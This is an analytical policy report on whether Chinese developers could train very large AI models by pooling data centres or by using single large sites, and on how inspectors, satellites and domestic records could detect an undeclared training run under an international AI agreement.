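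In ordinary training, accelerators exchange results at every step, so a link between two sites would have to carry a lot of data. If a model had a trillion parameters and the change to each one took up 16 bits, two sites sharing the work would each have to send the other about 2 terabytes at every step. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, that would take 160 seconds, while the arithmetic might take 16, so the accelerators would be idle for about nine-tenths of the time.

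Connections inside a data centre are much faster. Blablová and Rahman report that Nvidia's NVLink lets a single chip exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbours. That is 72 times the speed of that entire long-distance link. An owner could install more fibre between sites, and a hundred such links would cut the exchange to under two seconds. Money can therefore solve part of the distance problem, but it buys a dedicated connection between particular sites and doesn't turn a national network into one cluster.

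Combining different makers' chips in one training run is harder than combining chips in distant places. For example, Alibaba and China Telecom have opened a data centre with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips, according to Blackridge Research's *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips*. A training job written for Huawei's chips could not simply spread onto them, because Chinese makers use different software, communication systems and number formats. Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone has trained one model on several makers' chips. Existing platforms can send separate jobs to different chips, which is much easier. Gao Linli, an executive at the chip company Moore Threads, complained in July 2026 that adapting code to each maker's tools costs developers too much, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power*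 (2026).

Chinese officials describe the same obstacles. In April 2026 CAICT named mixed chips in different regions and network bottlenecks among the problems holding the industry back. An official list of research tasks, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, includes a system for managing mixed chips across regions. It also sets a 2026 goal of keeping a training job stable on a single 10,000-card cluster for at least 30 days. That goal suggests that an eight-month run across several clusters was still a long way off.

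A large training run would also have to compete with customers already using the machines. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 470 million hours on an H100 at 30 percent of its rated speed, or more than 900 million dollars' worth of computing at a rent of 2 dollars an hour. The large companies say they have no idle cards to spare, which would be cheap to take over. China Securities Journal (2026) reports that Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 percent in 2025 because it could not buy enough accelerators. The head of Tencent's cloud business, Tang Daosheng, told the newspaper that a computing network is far more than a heap of capacity, because each kind of work needs a different combination of computing, storage and distance from the data.

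Fang Lei, a cloud executive quoted in the same issue, is more optimistic. He says a company training a foundation model can already buy capacity from two suppliers and use both sites together over a fast private network. He also thinks the customer should decide how to combine them, since the customer cares most about the cost. Having a developer choose two compatible sites is much more practical than having a central platform assemble whatever capacity is free.

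### Training methods for distant sites

Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. Most of the recent work builds on a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which works as follows:

1. Each site receives a copy of the whole model and its own share of the training data.
2. It trains that copy alone for anything from a few dozen to several hundred steps.
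3. It then works out how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange, and sends only this difference.
4. A separate calculation combines the differences from all the sites into one update, and every site continues from the result.

With 500 steps between exchanges, the trillion-parameter model above would need 160 seconds of communication after every 8,000 seconds of work. The accelerators would lose about 2 percent of their time instead of 90 percent.

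Infrequent exchanges can make the model worse, because its copies drift apart between them. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares DiLoCo with ordinary training of a language model on two nodes, using perplexity, a score for predicting text (lower is better). Ordinary training reached 34.1. DiLoCo reached 35.4 (4 percent worse) with an exchange every 128 steps and 36.4 (7 percent worse) with one every 512, but the nodes exchanged thousands of times less data. With four nodes and an exchange every 128 steps, DiLoCo scored slightly better than ordinary training.

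Distributed training may work better for larger models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a review of the governance problems these methods raise, cites work by Charles and colleagues in which DiLoCo became more effective as models grew and sometimes beat ordinary training. But adding more sites may make training harder. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (July 2026) proposes a variant that scales better than DiLoCo as the number of workers rises, but it was tested on a model with only 178 million parameters.

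#### The largest tests

Google published the most thorough test, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, in April 2026. In earlier versions of DiLoCo, every group of chips had to wait for the slowest. In this version, a central program accepts updates from whichever groups are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. Google trained models of up to 9 billion parameters across eight groups of chips, and they did about as well as models trained the ordinary way. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with about a hundredth of the bandwidth averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary training.

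Two of Google's other experiments tested conditions similar to those in a computing pool. In one, researchers combined two types of Google chips, and the slowest group was 18 percent slower than the fastest even before they added artificial delays. The new method kept every group busy and matched the quality of a run in which the groups waited for one another. In the other, they simulated spare capacity that comes and goes, as it might between day and night. When the number of groups rose from 4 to 16 for part of the run, training time fell by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent under the ordinary method.

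These results make pooling more plausible, but they come from small runs. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data. Google's 5-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²² operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the Grok 4 estimate. Google simulated the paper's "millions of chips" by using thousands of real chips and imitating the failures that would occur in a much larger system. Both chip types were also Google's own, so the test provides little evidence about combining Huawei's chips with Alibaba's.

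Some researchers claim to have trained much larger models. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a system for training models of more than 100 billion parameters on slowly connected clusters, with a 357-fold gain in speed and a negligible loss of quality. That gain must be relative to ordinary training over the same slow links, because a slow network cannot make accelerators faster than they would be in one building. Other tests have used smaller models. In *NoLoCo* (2025), researchers replaced the exchange among all sites with exchanges within small groups and trained models of up to 6.8 billion parameters. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that researchers had mostly checked how well DiLoCo models predict text, and seldom how well they do useful tasks after further training.

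DiLoCo also requires each site to hold and train a copy of the whole model, which rules out the small centres that many local governments have built. A realistic pool might consist of eight clusters with 10,000 Ascend 910Cs each. Ignoring interruptions and any loss of quality, they would finish a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations in about 32 days and one of 5 × 10²⁶ in about 320. The smaller run looks technically possible if all eight clusters have the same chips and their owners agree. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works for a run of either size.

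### The 98 percent claim

China has a research network that supposedly lets distant computing centres work together with little loss of efficiency. The network, known in English as both the Future Network Test Facility and the China Environment for Network Innovation, links 40 cities with about 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre. Its director, Liu Yunjie, told the state-run Science and Technology Daily that the connected centres reach 98 percent of the efficiency of a single centre, according to Gizmodo. He named training large models among its uses.

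In the best-documented test, a file transfer, the network carried 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours, China Daily reported. Tom's Hardware put the distance at 1,000 kilometres. The average speed was therefore 100 gigabits per second, the same as the link in the example above, on which ordinary training of a trillion-parameter model would waste nine-tenths of the time. A file transfer is also easier than training, because data flows in one direction and a short delay does no harm.

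Liu said that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes more than 500,000 steps, and that each step takes about 16 seconds on the network and over 20 seconds longer without it, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post that cites the South China Morning Post. These figures compare the network with a worse one, so they can't show how it compares with a single data centre. The worse network may have been very slow. The same post says the telescope data would have taken 699 days to transfer over the ordinary internet, which implies a connection of less than 10 megabits per second.

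None of these accounts gives the number of accelerators, the sites that took part or the quality of the finished model. The 98 percent figure could be a real measurement from a small job at two well-connected sites. The Chinese Academy of Engineering describes the facility as a place to test new network designs, and nothing in the reports suggests that the facility has joined computing centres in 40 cities for one large training run.

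*Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at China Telecom and Huawei, is better evidence of what Chinese engineers can do. The researchers trained a language model on 1,024 graphics processors in two data centres 120 kilometres apart. They reorganised the exchanges inside each centre, adjusted the traffic from individual servers and gave priority to the most urgent data. The distance reduced performance by only 3 percent. This makes a figure of 98 percent believable for two nearby sites, but the test used about a hundredth as many processors as China's largest clusters, over less than a tenth of the distance from Beijing to Guizhou.

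### China's largest single sites

The 52 sites with more than 10,000 accelerators each vary widely in computing power. Ten thousand Nvidia H20s would take about 36 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Only a handful of known sites could finish one in a year or so.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, holds Ascend 910B and 910C chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s and has 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Satellite images show one building running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August. Epoch expects a fourth by the end of 2026, which would bring the site to the equivalent of 104,000 H100s, and a total of 141,000 in early 2028. It infers these figures from cooling equipment, chip supply and a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent for the whole district, so they could be far off for this site.

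Horinger may not be a single cluster. Its three working buildings are in two separate zones, and satellite images don't show whether a fast network joins them, though connecting buildings on one campus is much easier than connecting sites in different cities. The two buildings in the southern zone together have about 62,000 H100e and would need more than ten months to complete the larger run on their own.

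The data-centre company VNET runs a site at Ulanqab, in the same province, that seems to be larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts it at 123,000 H100e, all on Ascend 910Cs, and suggests that ByteDance may own and use the chips. VNET has said that the campus is intended for large language models and handles training-related requests. The estimate implies about 160,000 cards, a quarter of the 653,000 that SemiAnalysis (2025) expected Huawei to ship in 2025. Such a large share for one site is a reason for some caution about the estimate.

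| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 MW | 159 days | 16 days |
| Huawei, Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 241 days | 24 days |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 32,000 | 169 MW | 20 months | 61 days |

The estimate for Alibaba comes from Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*. The Zhangbei site has almost the same power as Horinger but less than half the computing capacity, because it uses H20 chips.

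The Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou is the clearest case of a single very large machine. Its builders completed it on 10 July 2026 in a room of 2,000 square metres, according to Global Times (2026). Construction of a second Chinese-made system with 100,000 cards has begun. Li Bin, the chief designer, said the Sugon 8000 could serve 5 to 10 percent of China's demand for tokens if it did nothing else. Global Times doesn't give the machine's rated speed for AI work. The machine could finish the larger run in about eight months only if its cards are as fast as the Ascend 910C.

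Companies are planning even bigger sites. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The company plans to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Epoch's projection for Horinger implies that a 950DT provides about half the computing power of an H100, so the DeepSeek site would have about as much computing power as Horinger has today. Envision Group opened a campus in Ulanqab in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, which Global Times calls China's biggest AI computing park. Its installed capacity is not public.

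These sites are small by American standards. Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre by Epoch AI's estimate. This implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100e, and at the same 30 percent it could complete the larger run in 17 days. A Chinese developer could still complete the run at Horinger, but it would take months.

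### Whether developers can train on Chinese chips

Most of the capacity at Horinger and Ulanqab is useful for a large run only if Ascend chips can train large models reliably. Until recently there was little evidence that they could. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman reported that Huawei's own published training runs had used only several thousand chips each. They described Huawei's software as prone to bugs and crashes, and said that many Chinese developers ran finished models on Ascend chips but kept their Nvidia chips for training. Of the 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 that they examined, over 90 percent had used Western hardware.

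A much larger example followed in June 2026, when the delivery company Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The model uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 10²⁵ operations, which is the European threshold. Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out the 910C and suggests the older 910B or a similar chip.

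Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 33 days and finds Meituan's account technically feasible and consistent, but nobody outside the company has verified that account. Meituan reported no unrecoverable errors, but did not publish the run's actual duration, the speed achieved or the time lost to failures. If the estimate is right, the same cluster would need four and a half years for a run the size of Grok 4's. LongCat is therefore good evidence that Chinese chips can support a run of 10²⁵ operations, but much weaker evidence that they can support one 50 times larger.

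Other leading developers may still prefer Nvidia for their most important runs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham thinks these could handle most of the serving of DeepSeek's models and much of the training after the initial run, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for V4's initial run. Public records are inconclusive, since Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable developer, Zhipu, that names Ascend chips in its training documents, and no sign of the hardware used for at least 40 percent of top models.

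Newer chips should shorten training runs. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, which he puts at 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, in 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days that depends largely on reliability. At the per-chip speed implied by the 49-day estimate, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take nearly three years on 50,000 chips and 10 to 11 months on the 160,000 that DeepSeek wants to install.

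### Why one large site is the likelier host

A single large site is much more likely to host a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations than capacity pooled by the state. VNET's Ulanqab site alone has slightly more capacity than everything the national platform could schedule at the end of 2025. It has one type of chip, if Epoch is right, and may have only one customer. A government that wanted the run done would find it easier to take over such a site for most of a year than to clear other work from dozens of smaller sites and make them work together.

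Pooling looks more attractive for a run a tenth the size, because it needs fewer sites and is closer to what researchers have tried. It would still make sense mainly if the big sites were too busy or too closely watched, since a large single site could finish that run in about a month, and a 50,000-card cluster like Meituan's could finish it in five or six months. CAICT likewise recommends high-end clusters of at least 10,000 cards for training foundation models, and smaller centres for inference, fine-tuning and models of up to about 10 billion parameters.

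A company linking a few of its own sites is more plausible than a national pool. It can choose matching chips, lay fibre between the sites and move its own customers elsewhere. Neighbouring sites would be easiest to link because distance would hardly matter. Horinger New Area has 62 computing centres, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Hohhot, the city it belongs to, has about 120 EFLOPS of AI capacity by the figures in 廉's article, nominally enough to finish the larger run in 161 days. The centres belong to different owners and probably contain several kinds of chips, so only part of that capacity could work together.

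The state's pool also contains at least one very large machine, the Sugon 8000, which joined the national scheduling system after the 110 EFLOPS figure came out. If officials assigned a training run to it, the run would count as scheduled through the national network, although all the computing would take place in one room in Zhengzhou.

Scattered capacity would be more useful for the work around the main run. Small experiments, tests of finished models and the production of artificial training data can run on separate machines. So can much of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many possible answers and learns from those that score well. Generating the answers takes most of the computing, and the machines doing it do not need to exchange results at every step. A developer could therefore run the initial training at one large site and spread much of the later work across a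 pool. An agreement that counted only the initial run would exclude the later work, however many operations it took.

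## What traces an undeclared training run would leave

A training run of a given size uses roughly the same number of card-hours however many cards share the work. An Ascend 910C running at 30 percent of its rated speed does about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a run of 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold, takes about 12 million card-hours. That is 51 days on 10,000 cards, or five days on 100,000.

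A training run therefore leaves a shorter trace at a larger site. Five busy days are easy to miss in a monthly average, but an official who added up each customer's card-hours would get 12 million however long the run took. How much anyone could find depends on their access. Chinese officials have domestic records, foreign researchers have public material and satellite images, and inspectors would have whatever an agreement gave them.

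### What Chinese officials could find in their own files

Government offices and state-owned companies already hold several kinds of record that a large run would affect.

| Record | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly load by customer, as in Xiamen | Many cards busy for days on end | Whether they were training a model or serving one |
| Electricity bills | A site drawing a lot of power | Which customer and which job |
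| State operators' invoices | Who rented how many cards, and for how long | Whether the cards did any work |
| Voucher claims | A small part of one customer's rental | The rest of the bill |
| Procurement files | Cards and network equipment bought | What anyone did with them |

Only the load readings would reveal a long job on many cards. Xiamen's platform also collects data on network use, which might help to identify training. A chatbot exchanges data with its users all day, usually less at night, while a training run sends little data out of the building. This would work only if the network readings cover traffic entering and leaving the building.

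Invoices and voucher claims show that a customer rented cards. A bill for 12 million card-hours would give officials good reason to ask questions, but the customer could have used that time to serve a finished model rather than train a new one. Voucher claims are less useful, since even the maximum Zhejiang pays would cover only about 8 percent of the cost of a run at the European threshold.

A company that trains on its own cards has no rental invoice or voucher. Officials would have to notice its site in the industry ministry's register, then learn from the electricity bill or a load reading that the site had been busy. Different offices hold these records, and nothing published suggests that anyone routinely compares them.

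### How outsiders estimate a site's capacity

Nearly all the electricity that a data centre's chips use turns into heat. The equipment that removes this heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI uses this to estimate the capacity of sites such as Huawei's at Horinger, in roughly four steps:

1. Analysts look for buildings with enough cooling for AI chips. At Horinger they found it in the western and southern zones but not in the northern one.
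2. They use the visible cooling equipment, such as the number and size of the fans, to estimate how much heat a building can remove and so how much power its computers can draw.
3. They work out which chips the owner could have obtained, and convert the power into a number of chips and a total speed. Company disclosures help at this stage.
4. They look for signs that the building is running.

The signs can be very small. Many satellites photograph different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves coloured streaks in the image. Epoch saw such streaks on Building 1 in June 2025. In March 2026 there was water vapour above that building's cooling towers, but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May the fans on Building 4 were turning and cars were parked outside.

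Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) calls it one of the most useful substitutes, because operators rarely publish the speed of their hardware. The paper also warns that chips differ in efficiency, and that AI clusters are hard to tell from ordinary ones without knowing their hardware. For example, an analyst who mistook the H20s at Alibaba's Zhangbei site for Ascend chips would overestimate the site's capacity from its power use by a factor of more than two.

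Analysts can also work in the opposite direction, from chips to power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, use this formula:

peak power = chip's maximum power × number of chips × 2.03 × building overhead

The factor of 2.03 accounts for the rest of the server and the network, and the building overhead accounts for cooling and power losses. The result is the theoretical peak power consumption. Average consumption is usually a fraction of that, so even a perfect estimate of the peak would not show how heavily the chips were used.

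These methods measure a site's capacity but reveal very little about how it is used. Spinning fans look the same whether the chips below are training a model or answering questions. Epoch's Horinger timeline also has a gap of almost nine months, from June 2025 to March 2026. The site as it now stands could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a gap that long. A government with its own satellites could look much more often, but it still couldn't tell from the fans whether the chips were training a model.

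Satellites are more useful for finding large sites that a country has left out of a declaration. Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had only 110 to 225 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023, and that about a fifth of data centres of all sizes were in China. Companies have built many more since, but an intelligence agency could still examine the largest individually.

### How much outsiders have located

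Foreign researchers have found only part of China's capacity. Pilz and colleagues compiled a worldwide dataset of AI supercomputers, which they defined as systems on one campus with at least 1 percent of the speed of the leading system when they opened. The Chinese systems in it made up between 10 and 20 percent of the national capacity in 16-bit arithmetic that the market researcher IDC estimated for each year from 2020 to 2024. The dataset's coverage of systems large enough to qualify is probably somewhat higher, since IDC's total includes smaller machines.

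Newer counts look better at first.

| Count | Located in China | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, end of 2024 | 146 EFLOPS | 725 EFLOPS (IDC) | 20% |
| Strider and SCSP, operating sites, March 2025 | 350 EFLOPS | 788 EFLOPS (official, June 2025) | 44% |
| Federal Reserve, July 2025 | 359 EFLOPS | 788 EFLOPS (official, June 2025) | 46% |
| Epoch AI, the three large sites in the previous section, late 2026 | 233 EFLOPS | 2,592 EFLOPS (official, September 2026) | 9% |

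The improvement in 2025 may not be real. Strider and SCSP counted the full planned size of partly built centres. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* and Pilz and colleagues both use Epoch's data, but the Federal Reserve's figure for December 2024, 349 EFLOPS, is more than twice that of Pilz and colleagues. Pilz and colleagues removed possible duplicates, doubtful reports and systems that might be spread over several sites. The Federal Reserve added up each system's reported capacity and may have removed fewer entries.

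The Federal Reserve's figure for China rose by only 10 EFLOPS in the seven months to July 2025, while its figure for the United States rose by 482. China surely installed more than that, so researchers were probably finding fewer of the new sites. Epoch's satellite estimates are a more promising source because they do not depend on an owner's announcement. The three sites are only a selection of very large ones, so satellites may be able to find more than their 9 percent.

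Coverage is worst for the companies most likely to train large models. Pilz and colleagues had located about 3 percent of ByteDance's reported Nvidia chips. They could assign none to Tencent, because they didn't know the hardware or speed of the two Tencent systems they had found. Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, or give one total for several campuses. Owners may also wait months before announcing a system.

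The researchers also tried to match the 25 largest known Chinese training runs to machines in their dataset. They matched eight, but in four of these cases they knew about the machine only from the developer's account of the run. Another eight had a plausible but unconfirmed match, and nine had none. Developers had already made all 25 models public, so an undeclared run would be much harder to trace. Outsiders learned about Meituan's run on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators because Meituan announced it.

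### What verification proposals require

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model, set out the plan that much later work builds on. It has three parts:

1. Each accelerator occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in its memory, in a form that inspectors can check later.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors match the snapshots to this record and can repeat short stretches of the training to test whether it is genuine.
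3. Governments track accelerators through the supply chain, so that nobody can gather a large number without the inspectors' knowledge.

Inspectors would not have to examine every card. If a hidden run used a fraction *f* of the cards and inspectors choose *n* cards at random, the probability of missing the run is:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the run used 20,000 of a site's 100,000 cards, and the cards had kept genuine snapshots, inspectors who examined 30 cards would miss it about once in 800 attempts. But they can only choose from cards they know about, so the chip inventory is the most important part of the plan, and smuggled chips are a serious problem for it.

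Later proposals add ways to check the same facts. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods by the access they need. Satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need its permission. The other two, checking where chips are and having chips report their own use, depend on rules for the hardware.

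*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The attached devices could be important in China, which has more than a million Huawei accelerators, because foreign inspectors would have little reason to trust data from a chip's security features if its maker answers to the inspected government. Much of this technology does not exist yet or still needs serious testing.

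Heim, Fist and colleagues propose a more modest start in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Cloud companies already measure how much computing each customer buys, so they could keep records of their largest customers and share those records with a regulator. China's state telecom operators could do this easily. This reporting would not cover companies that train on their own machines.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The Shanghai notice exempts sites that could hold about 200 H100s, more than twelve times that limit. But if companies complied, the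 Shanghai register would cover every relevant site in the city for an agreement aimed only at very large runs.

| Requirement | What China's programmes record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| List of large sites | Ministry register of sites above 100 standard racks | Foreign access, and proof that it is complete |
| Chip inventory | Make and model of every card in Xiamen | A published national equivalent, and serial numbers |
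| Chip tracking | Procurement files of state buyers | Smuggled chips and many private purchases |
| Workload records | Hourly load by customer in Xiamen | Individual jobs and snapshots of models |
| Protection against false reports | Digital signature by the operator's software | Measurements that the operator cannot alter |
| Outside checks | None in the published rules | Inspections, interviews and independent devices |

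In at least some cities, China's programmes already collect much of the basic information about sites and customers. They are much further from meeting the requirements for workload records and outside checks. Officials designed the platforms to sell computing time, and a buyer does not need proof of what other customers trained.

### A state-owned site declared as a commercial cloud

Suppose China has signed an agreement that requires it to report all training runs above 10²⁵ operations. A state-owned company declares a site with 100,000 Ascend 910Cs as a commercial cloud, giving the correct address and number of cards. One customer then uses the whole site for 26 days to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and nobody reports the run.

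The site has about 76,000 H100-equivalents. Its computers would need about 140 megawatts, assuming the same power per H100-equivalent that Epoch estimates for VNET's site at Ulanqab. The run would use 62 million card-hours.

| Observer | Could confirm | Could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese officials | One customer kept 100,000 cards busy for 26 days, if the site reports load as Xiamen's centres do | The purpose of the job, without questioning the customer or operator |
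| Foreign researchers | A very large data centre is running, with cooling for roughly 140 megawatts | The customer, the job and the exact number of cards |
| Inspectors with a site list and chip inventory | The cards and network match the declaration | What the cards did last month |
| Inspectors with workload records as well | One customer used five times the card-hours needed to reach the threshold | That the records are genuine, without an independent measurement |

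The chip count would match, so an agreement that provided only for hardware checks would not detect the run. The network could be a warning sign, because ordinary cloud customers rarely need 100,000 cards joined together, but a company might install such a network to attract large customers. Pilz and colleagues point out that an owner can upgrade an inadequate network for about 10 to 20 percent of the cost of an AI supercomputer, so inspectors would need to return or learn of large purchases of network equipment.

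If the operator claimed that the cards had been serving models, inspectors could ask who received the output. A site of this size, running at 20 percent of its rated speed on a model like DeepSeek's V3, would process about 17 trillion tokens a day, or around 6 percent of national use in July 2026 if that was 300 trillion a day. There should be users, bills and payments for that much work. Their absence would not prove that the site trained a model, since the cards might have been idle, but an operator who said they were idle would have to explain the electricity bill.

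Inspectors could settle the question with genuine snapshots from a random sample of cards. Since the run used every card, a handful would probably be enough. Without snapshots or something similar, they would have to build a case from invoices, load readings and interviews.

### Hiding a run from the state and hiding it with the state's consent

The site's managers might have sold the 26 days to a developer without telling Beijing. The central government would then be in breach of the agreement without knowing it, and would have good reason to find the run. Its domestic records would help, because the managers could falsify a load report but do not control the grid company's meter or the customer's accounts. Officials could also send auditors and punish anyone who lied to them.

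If a ministry had ordered the run, the same records would be much less useful to anyone abroad. The officials operating the platform could withhold the site's readings or change the description of the job before passing the records to inspectors. A more complete platform might even make a false declaration more convincing, because it would supply plausible detail about everything else.

Domestic records can help in this case only if outsiders can check them against something the Chinese government does not control. Inspectors could choose which cards to check and compare older copies of the register with the current one. Foreign governments could use satellite images and export records, or hear from an engineer who worked on the run, though Chinese secrecy law makes that dangerous for the engineer. A false account would have to agree with all of these sources.

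Real cases may fall between the two. "The state" includes ministries, provinces, city governments and companies with different owners, and a province could approve a run that Beijing knew nothing about. A military customer could also have approval from one part of the central government without the knowledge of the ministry that compiles the declaration. Other countries would probably hold Beijing responsible in every case, so it would need its own way to check what lower-level bodies tell it.

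Wider monitoring by the platforms makes it harder for a company or city to deceive Beijing, which helps foreign governments if Beijing intends to comply. It gives them little protection if Beijing does not, unless inspectors get access at the same time.

### The US–China dialogue of autumn 2026

China and the United States, the two governments most likely to need such an agreement, began talking about AI in September 2026, but declarations of computing capacity do not appear in the published accounts of their talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first AI dialogue had taken place during trade consultations in the United States. Vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it.

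After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, both governments promised another round in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither official statement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions chips, data centres or training runs. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American state broadcaster Voice of America, reported that experts expected a system for incident notices rather than comprehensive rules. One of them, the technology analyst Paul Triolo, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents.

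A requirement to report incidents could be a small step towards declarations. It would give officials in both countries a list of companies to contact and some practice in passing on sensitive information. But companies would report only after something had gone wrong, so a large training run that went smoothly would not be reported.

By mid-November even the incident channel was not working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said communication still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

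Bessent did raise one subject closer to verification, the testing of advanced models before release. He expected the two sides to exchange testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could help governments agree on which models are dangerous, but they would apply only to models that developers chose to submit.

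Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said that the two leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards for AI. Asked what these would be, he told an interviewer that they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* on the Romanian news site Realitatea.

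The next dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There seems to be no public account of its results.

American chip policy would make declarations harder to negotiate. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A full chip inventory would reveal which Chinese companies own smuggled Nvidia hardware and where they keep it. Those companies would have little reason to report it honestly unless Washington promised not to use the inventory to enforce its export controls.
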